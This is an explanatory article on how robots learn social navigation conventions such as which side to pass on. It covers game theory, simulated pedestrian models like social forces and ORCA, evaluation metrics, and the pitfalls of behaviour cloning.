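# Learning social behaviour by observing humans in simulated environments

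## Social conventions, simulation and learning from observation

Robots that carry meals through hospitals or parcels along pavements share space with people who follow mostly unwritten conventions, such as which side to pass on and who goes first through a door. Engineers can program these conventions one at a time or let a robot learn them from people. Because a half-trained robot is a hazard, much of that learning takes place in simulators with virtual pedestrians. Most of the research concerns movement among people on foot, a field known as social robot navigation. The simplest case is a robot and a person approaching each other head-on in a corridor.

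### The corridor game

Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor wide enough for two. Each can keep to their own right or left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up face to face along the same wall, and at least one of them has to stop or dodge. Game theorists would write this as a two-player game in which each player gets a payoff of 1 for a clean pass and 0 otherwise.

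| | Person keeps right | Person keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both right" is an equilibrium because neither party gains by switching sides alone. "Both left" is also an equilibrium, with the same payoff. In a third, each party picks a side by tossing a coin, and the expected payoff is one half each. If the person keeps right with probability p, the robot's expected payoff is p for keeping right and 1 − p for keeping left, so right is the better choice whenever p is above one half. But the table does not determine p. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping right is an equally good argument for keeping left. The robot therefore cannot choose a side by reasoning from the payoffs alone, and needs to know which side people in the building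 tend to keep to.

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) make the same point about roads in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*. They argue that without a rule, no optimisation favours driving on either side, but a robot that identifies and follows the local rule prevents conflicts.

The game omits several features of real encounters. Real walkers choose over several seconds, watch each other and correct themselves, and a collision harms the person more than the robot. These features matter because they allow a robot to get down the corridor without ever working out which side people use.

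### Conventions, norms and avoiding collisions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in his book *Convention* (1969). According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), his account and the work that followed it are arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that view, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group, which is a situation where people gain by coordinating and have more than one plausible way to do it. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either works if the group settles on it. A convention is therefore arbitrary in the sense that it could have been otherwise.

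Many regularities in behaviour are not conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts driving on the right in the United States, which is a convention, with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but which are not conventions. A convention also does not need an agreement. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without speaking. A convention persists because each person expects the others to follow it and, given that expectation, has reason to follow it too. A robot trained to always keep right matches the convention in a building where people keep right, but it does not keep right because they do, and it will continue to keep right in a building where people don't.

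*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle and colleagues, 2019) offers robot builders a definition of a norm, drawing on earlier work that includes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, where enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm in this sense, while putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody insists on it. People who break norms often meet with criticism or worse, but Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might never have needed any.

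The same regularity can be both a convention and a norm. If people keep right in an office corridor merely because it works, they have a convention, and once they start to frown at those who keep left, they also have a norm. Nobody in the corridor gains by switching sides alone, so a learner that pursues only its own reward has reason to follow the convention. The norm against pushing into a queue can create a different incentive, because the person who pushes in gains. The same learner would push in too unless its designers had penalised it for doing so.

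A robot can avoid collisions without following any social convention. If it stops against the wall whenever somebody comes near, it will hardly ever hit anyone. A robot with good sensors and quick steering could instead swerve around each walker at the last moment, on whichever side happened to be free. Both robots are safe in the narrow sense of not touching people, but neither has learned anything about how the people in the building pass each other.

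A robot could learn quite a lot about which side to pass on by watching people, since every encounter shows the regularity. Malle and colleagues are more doubtful about norms in general. When people comply with a prohibition, there is nothing to observe. A behaviour that everybody shows may only be something that everybody likes. On a hot beach, for example, people both eat ice cream and stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. A robot could tell norms from preferences by observing disapproval, but people express it less often in communities that keep their norms well. Norms also depend on context. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in various everyday scenes, 95 per cent of the answers were specific to the scene. They concluded that observation alone will not produce a norm-competent agent, and recommended that designers build in a starting set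 of norms for the agent to update by watching, asking and taking instruction.

### How a robot comes to keep right

A robot's policy is the function that turns its observations into its next action, and training adjusts this function. In the corridor, the policy takes in the distance to the walls and the position and speed of the person ahead, and returns a steering command and a speed.

In behaviour cloning, engineers record how people steer past each other and train the policy to reproduce what people did in each situation. If the recordings come from a building where people keep right, the robot learns to keep right too. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward, a number that the designers assign to outcomes. They might add 1 for reaching the destination, subtract 1 for touching somebody and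 subtract a small amount for every second taken.

Such a reward does not specify a side, so the robot has to learn the convention from the other walkers. If they keep right, a robot that keeps left loses time dodging them, and keeping right earns a higher reward. If the simulated people always move out of the way, the reward is the same on either side and training does not favour the convention. The behaviour of the simulated people therefore matters as much as the reward.

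A policy learned in either way can fail under distribution shift, when the situations it meets in use differ from those in training. In the corridor game, if 95 per cent of the people in training keep right, a policy that always keeps right earns 0.95 per encounter. In a building where 95 per cent keep left, the same policy earns 0.05, much worse than the 0.5 it would get by choosing at random.

Distribution shift can also occur when people adapt to the robot. Participants in the 2022 symposium behind the guidelines of Francis and colleagues described robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers but then ran into visitors. A review afterwards concluded that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep their distance. The evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason for caution about any test in which the people have had practice with the robot.

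### Why simulate, and whom the robot observes there

A robot trained by reinforcement learning makes mistakes as it learns, and mistakes made near people can hurt them. Malle and colleagues say they would not want learning agents to experiment in social settings, and that such training could happen in virtual worlds instead. Collecting encounters with real people is also slow. For SACSoN, a dataset that Francis and colleagues review, a small robot drove itself around indoor spaces for 75 hours and met people a little over 4,000 times. At that rate, a million encounters would take about 18,750 hours, or more than two years without a break. A simulator can run many corridors at once, start every trial from identical conditions and measure distances exactly, so researchers can compare two policies on the same encounter.

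Malle and colleagues also object that building the virtual world may be as hard as building the norms into the agent directly. The objection is stronger for the corridor. Programming simulated walkers to keep right is easy, but a designer who does so already knows the convention and could have programmed the robot to follow it. Training in simulation yields new information about people only if some information about people went into the simulator. How much went in depends on what "observing humans in simulation" means, and researchers apply the idea to three quite different arrangements.

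In the most common kind of simulation, a model controls the pedestrians. The model may be a hand-written formula or a network trained on data, and it usually makes the simulated people reactive, meaning that they respond to the robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition of this kind, held in 2020 and 2021, in which a robot had to cross simulated homes among people who walked towards randomly chosen points, steered by a collision-avoidance formula called ORCA. The behaviour a robot observes in such a simulation reflects the designers' assumptions about people. The organisers listed simulating human movement among the challenges, because reaching a goal often required some negotiation over space and the simulated people sometimes behaved erratically.

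Other simulators replay recordings. SocNavBench moves its pedestrians along paths that researchers extracted from overhead video of real public spaces. The data therefore include whatever conventions those people followed, which is an advantage over a formula. But replayed pedestrians do not respond to the robot. Francis and colleagues point out that the movement stops being realistic as soon as the robot departs from what happened in the original scene, and that the recordings usually keep only people's positions on the ground, not their posture. In the corridor, a replayed pedestrian who kept right will walk straight through a robot standing in the way. The robot can learn which side people took among themselves, but not how they would have treated a robot.

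In the third arrangement, real people control the figures in the simulator through a keyboard or a headset. Because they bring their own habits and can respond to the robot, this is in principle the richest source of the three, but it is also rarer. The nearest example that Deitke and colleagues report is Habitat-Web, a web interface through which paid online workers steered an agent around scanned houses in search of objects such as beds. A policy trained to imitate them, and then refined with reinforcement learning, found its target in 60 per cent of trials in unfamiliar houses, the best success rate in that competition in 2022. This shows that people can supply usable demonstrations through a browser, but the task involved nobody else in the house, so the demonstrations contained no passing, yielding or queueing. People at a keyboard also cannot be bumped, so they may not leave as much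 space around others as they would in a real corridor.

### What counts as good social navigation

The guidelines of Francis and colleagues are the closest the field has to a common standard. About thirty researchers from universities and companies wrote them, releasing a preprint in 2023 and publishing the final version in *Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025. The guidelines define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, and perhaps improves.

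Francis and colleagues give eight principles for how a robot should behave around others. The first two are safety and comfort. Legibility means that others can tell where the robot is heading, and politeness covers both how it moves and what it signals. Social competency concerns conventions. They describe it as compliance with social norms, but their example, which side of the road to use, is a convention on Lewis's account. The robot should also understand other agents and take the initiative when, say, two parties dodge to the same side. A designer can treat these seven principles as quantities to optimise. The eighth, appropriateness to context, determines how much weight each of them gets. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite than one delivering the post.

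Legibility and initiative offer another solution to the corridor problem. A robot that moves early and visibly to one side changes p, because the person sees the move and can take the other side. Francis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot showed people beforehand how it signals its intentions, and conflicts in a hallway fell significantly. With this approach, people learn the robot's habits. It can work, and it may be the only option where no convention exists, but where there is one, it shifts the work of adapting from the robot to everyone it meets.

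Whether an evaluation notices that shift depends on the measure. Five are in regular use.

| Measure | Definition | What it registers if the robot keeps to the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal | A drop, if the encounter ends in deadlock |
| Collision rate | Average number of collisions per trial | A rise, if nobody dodges in time |
| Success weighted by path length (SPL) | Success, marked down for every detour | A drop, if the robot is the one that goes around |
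| Time in the personal zone | Share of the trial that the robot spends less than 1.2 metres from a person | A rise, if dodging keeps the two close for longer |
| Human ratings | Scores that people give for comfort, politeness and similar qualities | A drop, if the raters know the local convention and care about it |

For N trials, SPL is (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ), where Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and Pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that travels 25 metres to reach a goal when the shortest route is 20 metres scores 0.8 for that trial.

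The 1.2-metre threshold comes from the anthropologist Edward Hall's work on interpersonal distance, which also defines an "intimate" zone of 0.45 metres. Evaluations use different thresholds. The competition in simulated homes deducted points when the robot came within 0.5 metres of a person and ended the trial within 0.3. A single threshold also doesn't suit every building. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot and a person who are each half a metre across can pass with at most one metre between their centres, so every pass counts as an intrusion under the 1.2-metre threshold.

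Suppose a robot always keeps left in a building where people keep right, and people see it coming and cross over each time. It reaches the end of the corridor on every trial without touching anyone. Its path is straight, so its SPL is close to 1. If people cross early enough, it spends no longer in their personal zone than a robot on the correct side would. The robot does very well on the first four measures because people fully compensate for its error. Success rate and collision rate in particular show very little beyond the absence of collisions. The four measures detect a wrong convention only when the encounter goes badly enough to cause a crash, a deadlock, a detour or a scramble at close quarters.

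The standard card that Francis and colleagues give for the head-on encounter has the same gap. The ideal outcome on the card is that the robot goes around the person in a socially acceptable manner, and the robot fails only if it hits the person or runs out of time. Passing on the wrong side would show up only in the scores for comfort and politeness. None of the nineteen computed metrics that the guidelines recommend records the side on which the robot passed. The closest is the total time that a set of cooperating agents needs to reach their goals, which can reflect delay to the people as well as to the robot. Some researchers measure that burden on pedestrians directly.

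Many in the field regard human ratings as the gold standard. A person can report, for example, that a robot forced them to cross the corridor. But ratings are expensive, and they vary with culture and with who does the rating. Symposium participants reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day forgave the most. A low politeness score also does not show whether the robot took the wrong side or merely approached too fast. Francis and colleagues recommend using computed metrics in simulation to filter out bad policies, then validated surveys of people once a policy is reliable. When they wrote, existing practice did not yet match this recommendation. Of the nine benchmarks they compared, only one fully grounded its evaluation in human data, and it was a procedure for staging encounters with real people,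 without a simulator.

A direct test of whether a robot has learned a convention would be easy to add in simulation. Researchers could measure the share of encounters in which the robot passes on the side that the simulated people use, then mirror the people so that they keep to the other side, and measure again. A robot that has learned the group's convention should switch sides after watching the new group for a while. One with a fixed habit will score near 100 per cent in one world and near zero in the other, even if it never touches anyone in either.

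## How simulated people are made to move

Mirroring the simulated people can show whether a robot has learned a convention, but only if those people already keep to one side. That depends on how the simulator moves them. The two most common formulas, social forces and ORCA, don't include a preference for either side. Recordings, models trained on recordings and human players can all supply one, but each has drawbacks.

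### Social forces

Many simulators use a formula from two physicists at the University of Stuttgart. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), treated a pedestrian as if forces were pushing them around. The forces are not physical. They represent a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. The inputs are everybody's position and velocity, the walls and the person's next destination, and the output is an acceleration:

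dv/dt = (v⁰e − v)/τ + Σ (push from each other person) + Σ (push from each wall) + random variation

Here v is the person's velocity, e is the direction of the destination and v⁰ is their preferred walking speed. The goal term, (v⁰e − v)/τ, brings v back to the desired velocity, v⁰e, over a time τ, which Helbing and Molnár set to half a second. A wall d metres away pushes with a strength of 50·exp(−d/0.2) metres per second squared. The full model also includes attraction to things such as friends and shop windows.

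The push from another person depends on where that person is heading. It is the slope of a potential, 2.1·exp(−b/0.3), with b = ½√((d₁ + d₂)² − s²). Here d₁ is the distance to the other person's current position, d₂ is the distance to where they will be in two seconds, and s is how far they will walk in that time. As a result, each walker pushes others away from an elliptical area that extends ahead of them.

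Suppose Anna is walking at 1.2 m/s along a corridor 2 metres wide and would like to walk at 1.3 m/s. Ben is 2 metres ahead, coming towards her at 1.3 m/s. From her point of view, Anna's path is 0.3 metres to the right of Ben's, and she is 0.8 metres from the right-hand wall. Then d₁ is 2.02 metres, d₂ is 0.67, s is 2.6 and b is 0.35. The terms are as follows, in metres per second squared.

| Term | Forwards | To Anna's right |
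|---|---|---|
| Goal | +0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| Right-hand wall | 0 | −0.9 |
| Left-hand wall | 0 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **−0.2** | **+1.7** |

After a time step of 0.1 seconds, Anna is moving forwards at 1.18 m/s and to the right at 0.17 m/s. She has moved about 12 centimetres forwards and nearly 2 to the right. The simulator calculates Ben's movement in the same way, then repeats the process for both from their new positions.

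If Anna had started 0.3 metres to the left of Ben's line, his push would have sent her left with equal strength. The side on which they pass depends on where they happened to start. If they had been several metres apart and exactly in line, his push would have pointed straight backwards, with no sideways part. Helbing and Molnár include the random variation partly to break such ties.

The formula produces people who keep their distance, slow down and dodge, but do not signal. With Ben 4 metres away, his push on Anna is below 0.01 metres per second squared, so neither of them makes the early, visible move to one side that a considerate walker might make. A companion paper by Helbing and Molnár, *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*, says that the observations behind the model mainly concern people heading purposefully for a destination. It excludes strolling tourists and notes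 that children move more irregularly. These limits matter for a robot in a museum or a children's ward.

### Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) works with velocities instead of forces. It takes the position, size and current velocity of everyone nearby, along with each person's preferred velocity, and computes a new velocity for the next fraction of a second.

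Suppose a robot and a person, each 0.6 metres across, are 4 metres apart and approaching each other at 1 m/s each, on parallel lines 0.2 metres apart. They will be level in two seconds, with their centres 0.2 metres apart, but they need 0.6 metres to avoid touching. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would lead to a collision within some chosen time. On a diagram of velocities, it is a cone that opens towards the other party, with its tip cut off because a very slow approach would not cause a collision within that time. The current relative velocity lies inside the cone, and ORCA calculates the smallest change that would bring it out. The pair need 0.4 metres more separation in two seconds, so the change is about 0.2 m/s sideways.

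The robot and the person then each make half of the change. The robot moves sideways at 0.1 m/s and the person at 0.1 m/s the other way. When there are several neighbours, each neighbour rules out a range of velocities, and the person takes the remaining velocity closest to their preferred one.

This settles the corridor game by construction, because both parties run the same calculation on the same data. They always agree on a side, whichever needs the smaller change. Real people don't share a calculation, so they sometimes dodge the same way and find a convention useful.

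The half-each rule also means that, given enough room, an ORCA pedestrian does nearly all of the avoiding when the robot drives straight on. At each update, the pedestrian makes half of the correction still needed to prevent a collision. After four quick updates, the pedestrian has made roughly 94 per cent of the full correction.

### Recordings, learned predictors and human players

SocNavBench takes its replayed paths from the ETH and UCY recordings, which cover five outdoor scenes according to Francis and colleagues. Researchers track each person from frame to frame and move a simulated figure along the same path at the same times. Flipping the recording left to right produces a group that keeps to the other side. But the paths fit the walls and benches of the original place, so an engineer cannot reuse them unchanged in a simulated hospital.

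A learned trajectory predictor can, in principle, reproduce habits from recorded data while also responding to people nearby. A well-known example is Trajectron++, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2020. It takes the recent path of each person and of those nearby, along with a map if there is one, and produces a probability distribution over the person's paths for the next few seconds. To move a simulated pedestrian, a simulator draws one path from the distribution, moves the pedestrian a short way along it, adds the new position to the history and repeats.

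If most people in a predictor's training data passed on the right, most of the people it generates should too, even in encounters that nobody filmed. Their response to the robot is weaker, because a predictor trained on people interacting with each other can only treat the robot as another person, and an aggressive robot quickly creates situations unlike anything in the data. Small errors also become part of the history used for later predictions, so a model that predicts three seconds well may drift when run for a minute. At least one experiment has compared robots trained among replayed, social-force and Trajectron++ pedestrians.

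Using human players avoids these modelling problems because a real person decides how the simulated one moves. Habitat 3.0, a simulator of homes, lets a player control the figure who shares the house with the robot. The player can hesitate, give way out of politeness or lose patience with a robot that keeps blocking the kitchen, and none of the formulas above has a term for any of these. The main limit is that people can only play in real time. A million 20-second encounters would take about 5,600 hours. Players are therefore better suited to testing a finished policy or recording demonstrations than to supplying all the practice that reinforcement learning needs.

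### Walls, doorways and patterns that look like conventions

A simulated pedestrian can get stuck behind a wall if walls only push people away. In the social force model, the goal term accelerates a stationary average walker towards the destination at 1.34/0.5, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. If the destination is directly behind a wall, the wall's repulsion balances this term about 0.6 metres from the wall, and the walker stops there. Helbing and Molnár avoid this by giving each person a route made of straight segments, with each corner as an intermediate goal. They treat a doorway as a gate, and the person heads for its nearest point. *SOCIALGYM* (Holtz and Biswas, 2021) similarly uses a route planner to find a path around fixed obstacles and social forces to handle moving ones.

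Route planners often work from a traversability map, a grid over the floor plan that marks where a body of a given width can go. They usually thicken every wall by the walker's radius and then plan a path for a single point. On the map, a 0.9-metre doorway becomes a 0.3-metre gap for a person 0.6 metres across and closes completely for a robot one metre across. The map also shows that two people 0.6 metres across cannot go through the doorway side by side, so one has to wait.

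The formulas also work poorly at doorways. If each side of a 0.9-metre doorway counts as a separate wall, the two sides together push an approaching person back with up to 3.7 metres per second squared. This exceeds the goal term's 2.7, so an average walker who stops in front of the door cannot start again unless their desired speed rises to nearly 1.9 m/s. Helbing and Molnár's published simulations used walkways 10 metres wide, and their parameters may need adjusting before simulated people can walk through a house.

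Crowding can also produce patterns that an observer would take for conventions. When simulated people entered the 10-metre walkway at random positions from both ends, they formed four lanes, each moving in one direction. Lanes form because people dodge less often when they walk behind others going the same way. Lanes are usually attributed to a preference for the side on which traffic drives, but Helbing and Molnár point out that their model has no such preference, since it treats left and right identically.

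Turn-taking at a narrow door has a similar explanation. Once one person gets through, others going the same way can follow easily. The crowd behind them thins out and pushes less, until people from the far side start coming through instead. Helbing and Molnár note that courtesy would not explain why the direction changes more often at wider doors. When there are two doors, people end up using each one in a single direction for long periods, even without signs.

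A robot that watched one of these simulated crowds might conclude that people keep right by convention. To check, researchers can rerun the simulation from many random starting positions. If people keep right in only about half of the runs, the pattern comes from crowding. A convention should make most runs favour the same side.

*SOCIALGYM 2.0* (Sprague, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that deliberately uses narrow spaces. Agents travel along a network of points and edges drawn over the floor plan, and at each step they either go or stop. Designers can send two agents along the same edge, which guarantees a conflict if they ignore each other. In the doorway test, agents that always chose to go, and relied on a planner to dodge at close range, succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with three agents, 4 per cent with four and none with five. A second set of agents could learn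 when to stop, and received an extra reward for getting through the contested spot in any order. They succeeded in 72, 84 and 64 per cent of trials. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, and with ten agents the second set succeeded in only 4 per cent, but the gap still suggests that dodging alone does not get a group through a door. The designers chose the extra reward to encourage orderly queues, so any queue that forms this way is partly a result of that choice.

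### People who always make room and people who never do

The choice between reactive and replayed pedestrians affects what a robot learns about giving way. Reactive pedestrians, such as those simulated with ORCA, move out of the robot's way, so a robot that drives straight at them saves time and rarely hits anyone. If its reward counts only arrival, time and collisions, training will favour this behaviour, and the robot will learn to rely on people making room. In a real corridor, the same policy would force people against the wall and could injure someone looking at a phone.

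Replay has the opposite fault, because replayed pedestrians never give way. The robot has to avoid everyone, and at a busy doorway it learns to wait for a gap that may never come. Replayed people also walk into a robot that has already stopped, so training penalises it for collisions that a real person would have prevented. This error is probably the safer of the two, since it mainly delays the robot, although a robot that hesitates in a doorway also blocks other people.

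Francis and colleagues consider both solutions imperfect and call for better ones. They see a particular use for reactive models, which let researchers study how changing the robot's policy affects the outcome. Sprague and colleagues object to both solutions because real people pursue their own aims and sometimes compete for space. They instead give every agent its own policy and train all the agents together. The agents are then no longer guaranteed to cooperate, but they learn from a reward that the designers wrote, so their habits may still differ from those of real people.

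The competition in the iGibson simulator, which placed ORCA pedestrians in simulated homes, shows how these problems affect a benchmark. The robot received colour and depth images and the coordinates of its goal. Entrants trained their robots in eight homes, and the organisers tested them in five others. The score averaged one mark for arriving quickly and another for respecting personal space, and the best methods reached about 0.45 out of 1. Deitke and colleagues describe two common failures. Some robots were too cautious to clear obstacles in time, and others were so aggressive that they collided with people.

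Some robots could reach the goal only by coming closer to a person than the preferred distance in the rules. The organisers attributed the simulated people's erratic behaviour to the limits of the behaviour models and the cramped rooms. ORCA's design suggests how this could happen. In a tight space, walls and neighbours can together rule out every velocity. The formula then picks the least bad one, which may change abruptly from one moment to the next. A score of 0.45 therefore reflects failings in both the robots and the simulated people. The 2020 challenge also tested policies on a real robot, and performance fell significantly. The organisers attribute that drop to cameras, motors and details such as soft carpets, so it is little evidence of whether the simulated people were realistic.

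### What people can do in current simulators

To make simulated people less uniform, developers have mostly added behaviours on top of the social force model. Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023) observed that crowd models give everyone the same reaction to the same situation, so they wrote six reactions to a robot for *HuNavSim*. A "regular" person treats the robot as another pedestrian, and an "impassive" one treats it as an obstacle. A surprised person stops and stares, while a scared one slows down and keeps well away. A curious person approaches for about 30 seconds before losing interest, and a threatening one tries to block the robot's path for about 40 seconds.

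The current version, *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025), adds an option to draw the strength of each person's social forces at random. It also has more building blocks for behaviour trees, which are branching plans that select a person's next action according to what is happening. In the warehouse example, a worker notices the robot, walks over to inspect it and returns to his round. Later he looks at a colleague, starts a conversation once the colleague looks back, and then leads him out of the building. A robot in this warehouse can practise going around people in conversation, which it could not do in a crowd of social-force walkers with separate destinations.

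Arena is a larger platform. *Arena 4.0* (2024) added HuNavSim and a tool that generates environments from a written description. In *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (2026), Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues extend that tool, connect the platform to a photorealistic simulator from Nvidia, and add simulated people who run towards the robot, play with it or obstruct it.

| Simulator | What moves the people | What they can do |
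|---|---|---|
| SocialGym | A route planner and social forces | Walk back and forth between two points while avoiding others |
| SocialGym 2.0 | Social forces, or a learned policy for each agent | Go or wait at doorways, hallways and junctions, if they have learned to |
| SEAN 2.0 | Social forces | Cross the robot's path, follow and overtake, mainly in open spaces |
| HuNavSim 2.0 | Social forces with random variation, and behaviour trees | React to the robot in six ways, hold conversations, approach and follow |
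| Arena 5.0 | HuNavSim or other social-force models | Much of what HuNavSim offers, plus running at, playing with or obstructing the robot |

The appearance of these people has improved faster than the way they walk. Arena 5.0 can show a convincing construction worker, but the formula that steers him around the robot dates from 1995. The added variety is also designed more than measured. Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues chose the ranges for their random variation by testing how far different settings altered people's paths. Such a test can rule out absurd movement, but whoever sets up the simulation still has to decide how many visitors to a real hospital would be curious about a robot or scared of it.

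Likewise, an engineer who wants social-force pedestrians to keep right when passing has to add that rule, perhaps as a slight push to the right whenever somebody approaches or as a branch in a behaviour tree. The engineer must also decide how many pedestrians follow the rule and what they do when the robot keeps left.

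## Copying people's actions and inferring their preferences

Instead of writing such rules by hand, an engineer can have the robot learn from recordings of people. Behaviour cloning trains a robot to do what people did in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what people were trying to achieve, such as keeping their distance without walking too far out of their way, and the robot then pursues the same aims.

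### From recordings to a policy

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of observations and actions. In the corridor, engineers might record, ten times a second, the distance and speed of the oncoming person, the position of the walls and how the demonstrator steered. Overhead video shows only positions, so engineers have to calculate each person's steering from the change in position between frames.

The policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and returns a probability for every possible action. Training compares these probabilities with what the demonstrator did. The standard loss is

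L = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here N is the number of recorded steps, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aₜ after the observation oₜ. If the demonstrator stepped right and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the loss for the step is 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of recorded steps. Engineers hold back some of the recordings to check that the network also predicts steps it was not trained on.

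If people in the same situation stepped right nine times in ten, the loss is lowest when the policy steps right with probability 0.9. A robot that samples its actions from these probabilities will therefore copy the group's lapses as well as its convention, and keep left in one encounter out of ten. In the corridor game, among people who keep right 90 per cent of the time, the cloned policy earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per encounter, whereas a robot that always keeps right earns 0.9.

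Some networks return a single steering value and learn by minimising the squared error. This can fail badly when people act differently in the same situation. If half of them pass 0.4 metres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 0.4 metres to the right, the value with the lowest squared error is zero, and the robot drives straight at the obstacle. A network that returns probabilities can represent both options.

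A robot trained by behavioural cloning never has to act while it learns, which is attractive if it will work near people. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes this as both an advantage and a disadvantage, since it also prevents the agent from learning from the results of its own actions.

### How small mistakes accumulate

If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. DeepMind's agents chose 15 actions a second, so 100 steps took them less than seven seconds.

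A single mistake does little harm if the robot corrects it at the next step. But the recordings show only the situations that competent people get into, so a robot that drifts too close to the wall may see something that no demonstrator saw, make another mistake and drift further. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps in two extreme cases, one where the robot recovers from every mistake at once and one where every step after its first mistake is also wrong.

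| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps in the run | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, doubling the length of the run doubles the number of wrong steps for a robot that recovers from its mistakes and nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't.

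Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps. Let ε be the chance that the policy π disagrees with the expert π* in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, equal to a cost of 1 on every step of the run, so it guarantees nothing. Many cloned policies do much better than this worst case. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

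They also give a better bound for a policy that makes few mistakes in the situations it gets into itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Now ε is the error rate in the robot's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. Otherwise u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. For example, a robot that has drifted to the wrong side of a wide corridor can steer back in a second or two, but even an expert would struggle to free one that has wedged itself in a doorway opposite a crowd.

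To get a policy of this kind, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the robot clones the recordings.
2. The robot acts on its own policy, and engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. Engineers add the answers to the earlier recordings, retrain the policy on all of them and return to step 2.

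In a kart-racing game, a person supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings did not show what to do right up against one. Players trained with DAgger got into that position in early rounds, where the expert supplied the correct action, and they learned to get out of it.

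Pedestrian recordings probably have the same gap, because people who pass each other smoothly never show how to get out of a face-to-face stand-off. DAgger would fill the gap by letting a half-trained robot get into stand-offs, which is a reason to use a simulator. An expert then labels what the robot should have done. For this to work, the simulated people have to react sensibly when the robot does something odd. Replayed pedestrians ignore the robot, so the expert has no sensible action to recommend. The method is also hard for a human expert, who has to supply several correct actions a second for a robot that isn't carrying them out.

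### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A cloned policy can also predict people's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from video of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very accurately from the light alone, but on the road it would brake only when the light was already on, not for a pedestrian. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the network has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on seeing the pedestrian.

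Something similar could happen in the corridor. Suppose the demonstrator usually moves right first, and the oncoming person responds a moment later by moving aside. In most recorded steps where the demonstrator is moving right, the other person is moving aside too, so the policy may learn to move right when the other person moves aside. It will do well on held-out recordings, which contain the same pattern. But if the robot meets someone who is waiting for it to move first, both will keep walking until they are face to face.

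*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common case in which the misleading cue is the previous action. For example, a person might walk to a doorway, wait for somebody to come through and walk on. A 20-second recording of this at ten steps a second has 200 steps, and the person switches between walking and waiting at only two of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99 per cent of the time. It is wrong only when the person stops to give way and when they start walking again, which are the two steps that contain the social behaviour. A robot using this policy would walk into the doorway without stopping, and if something else stopped it, it would not start again.

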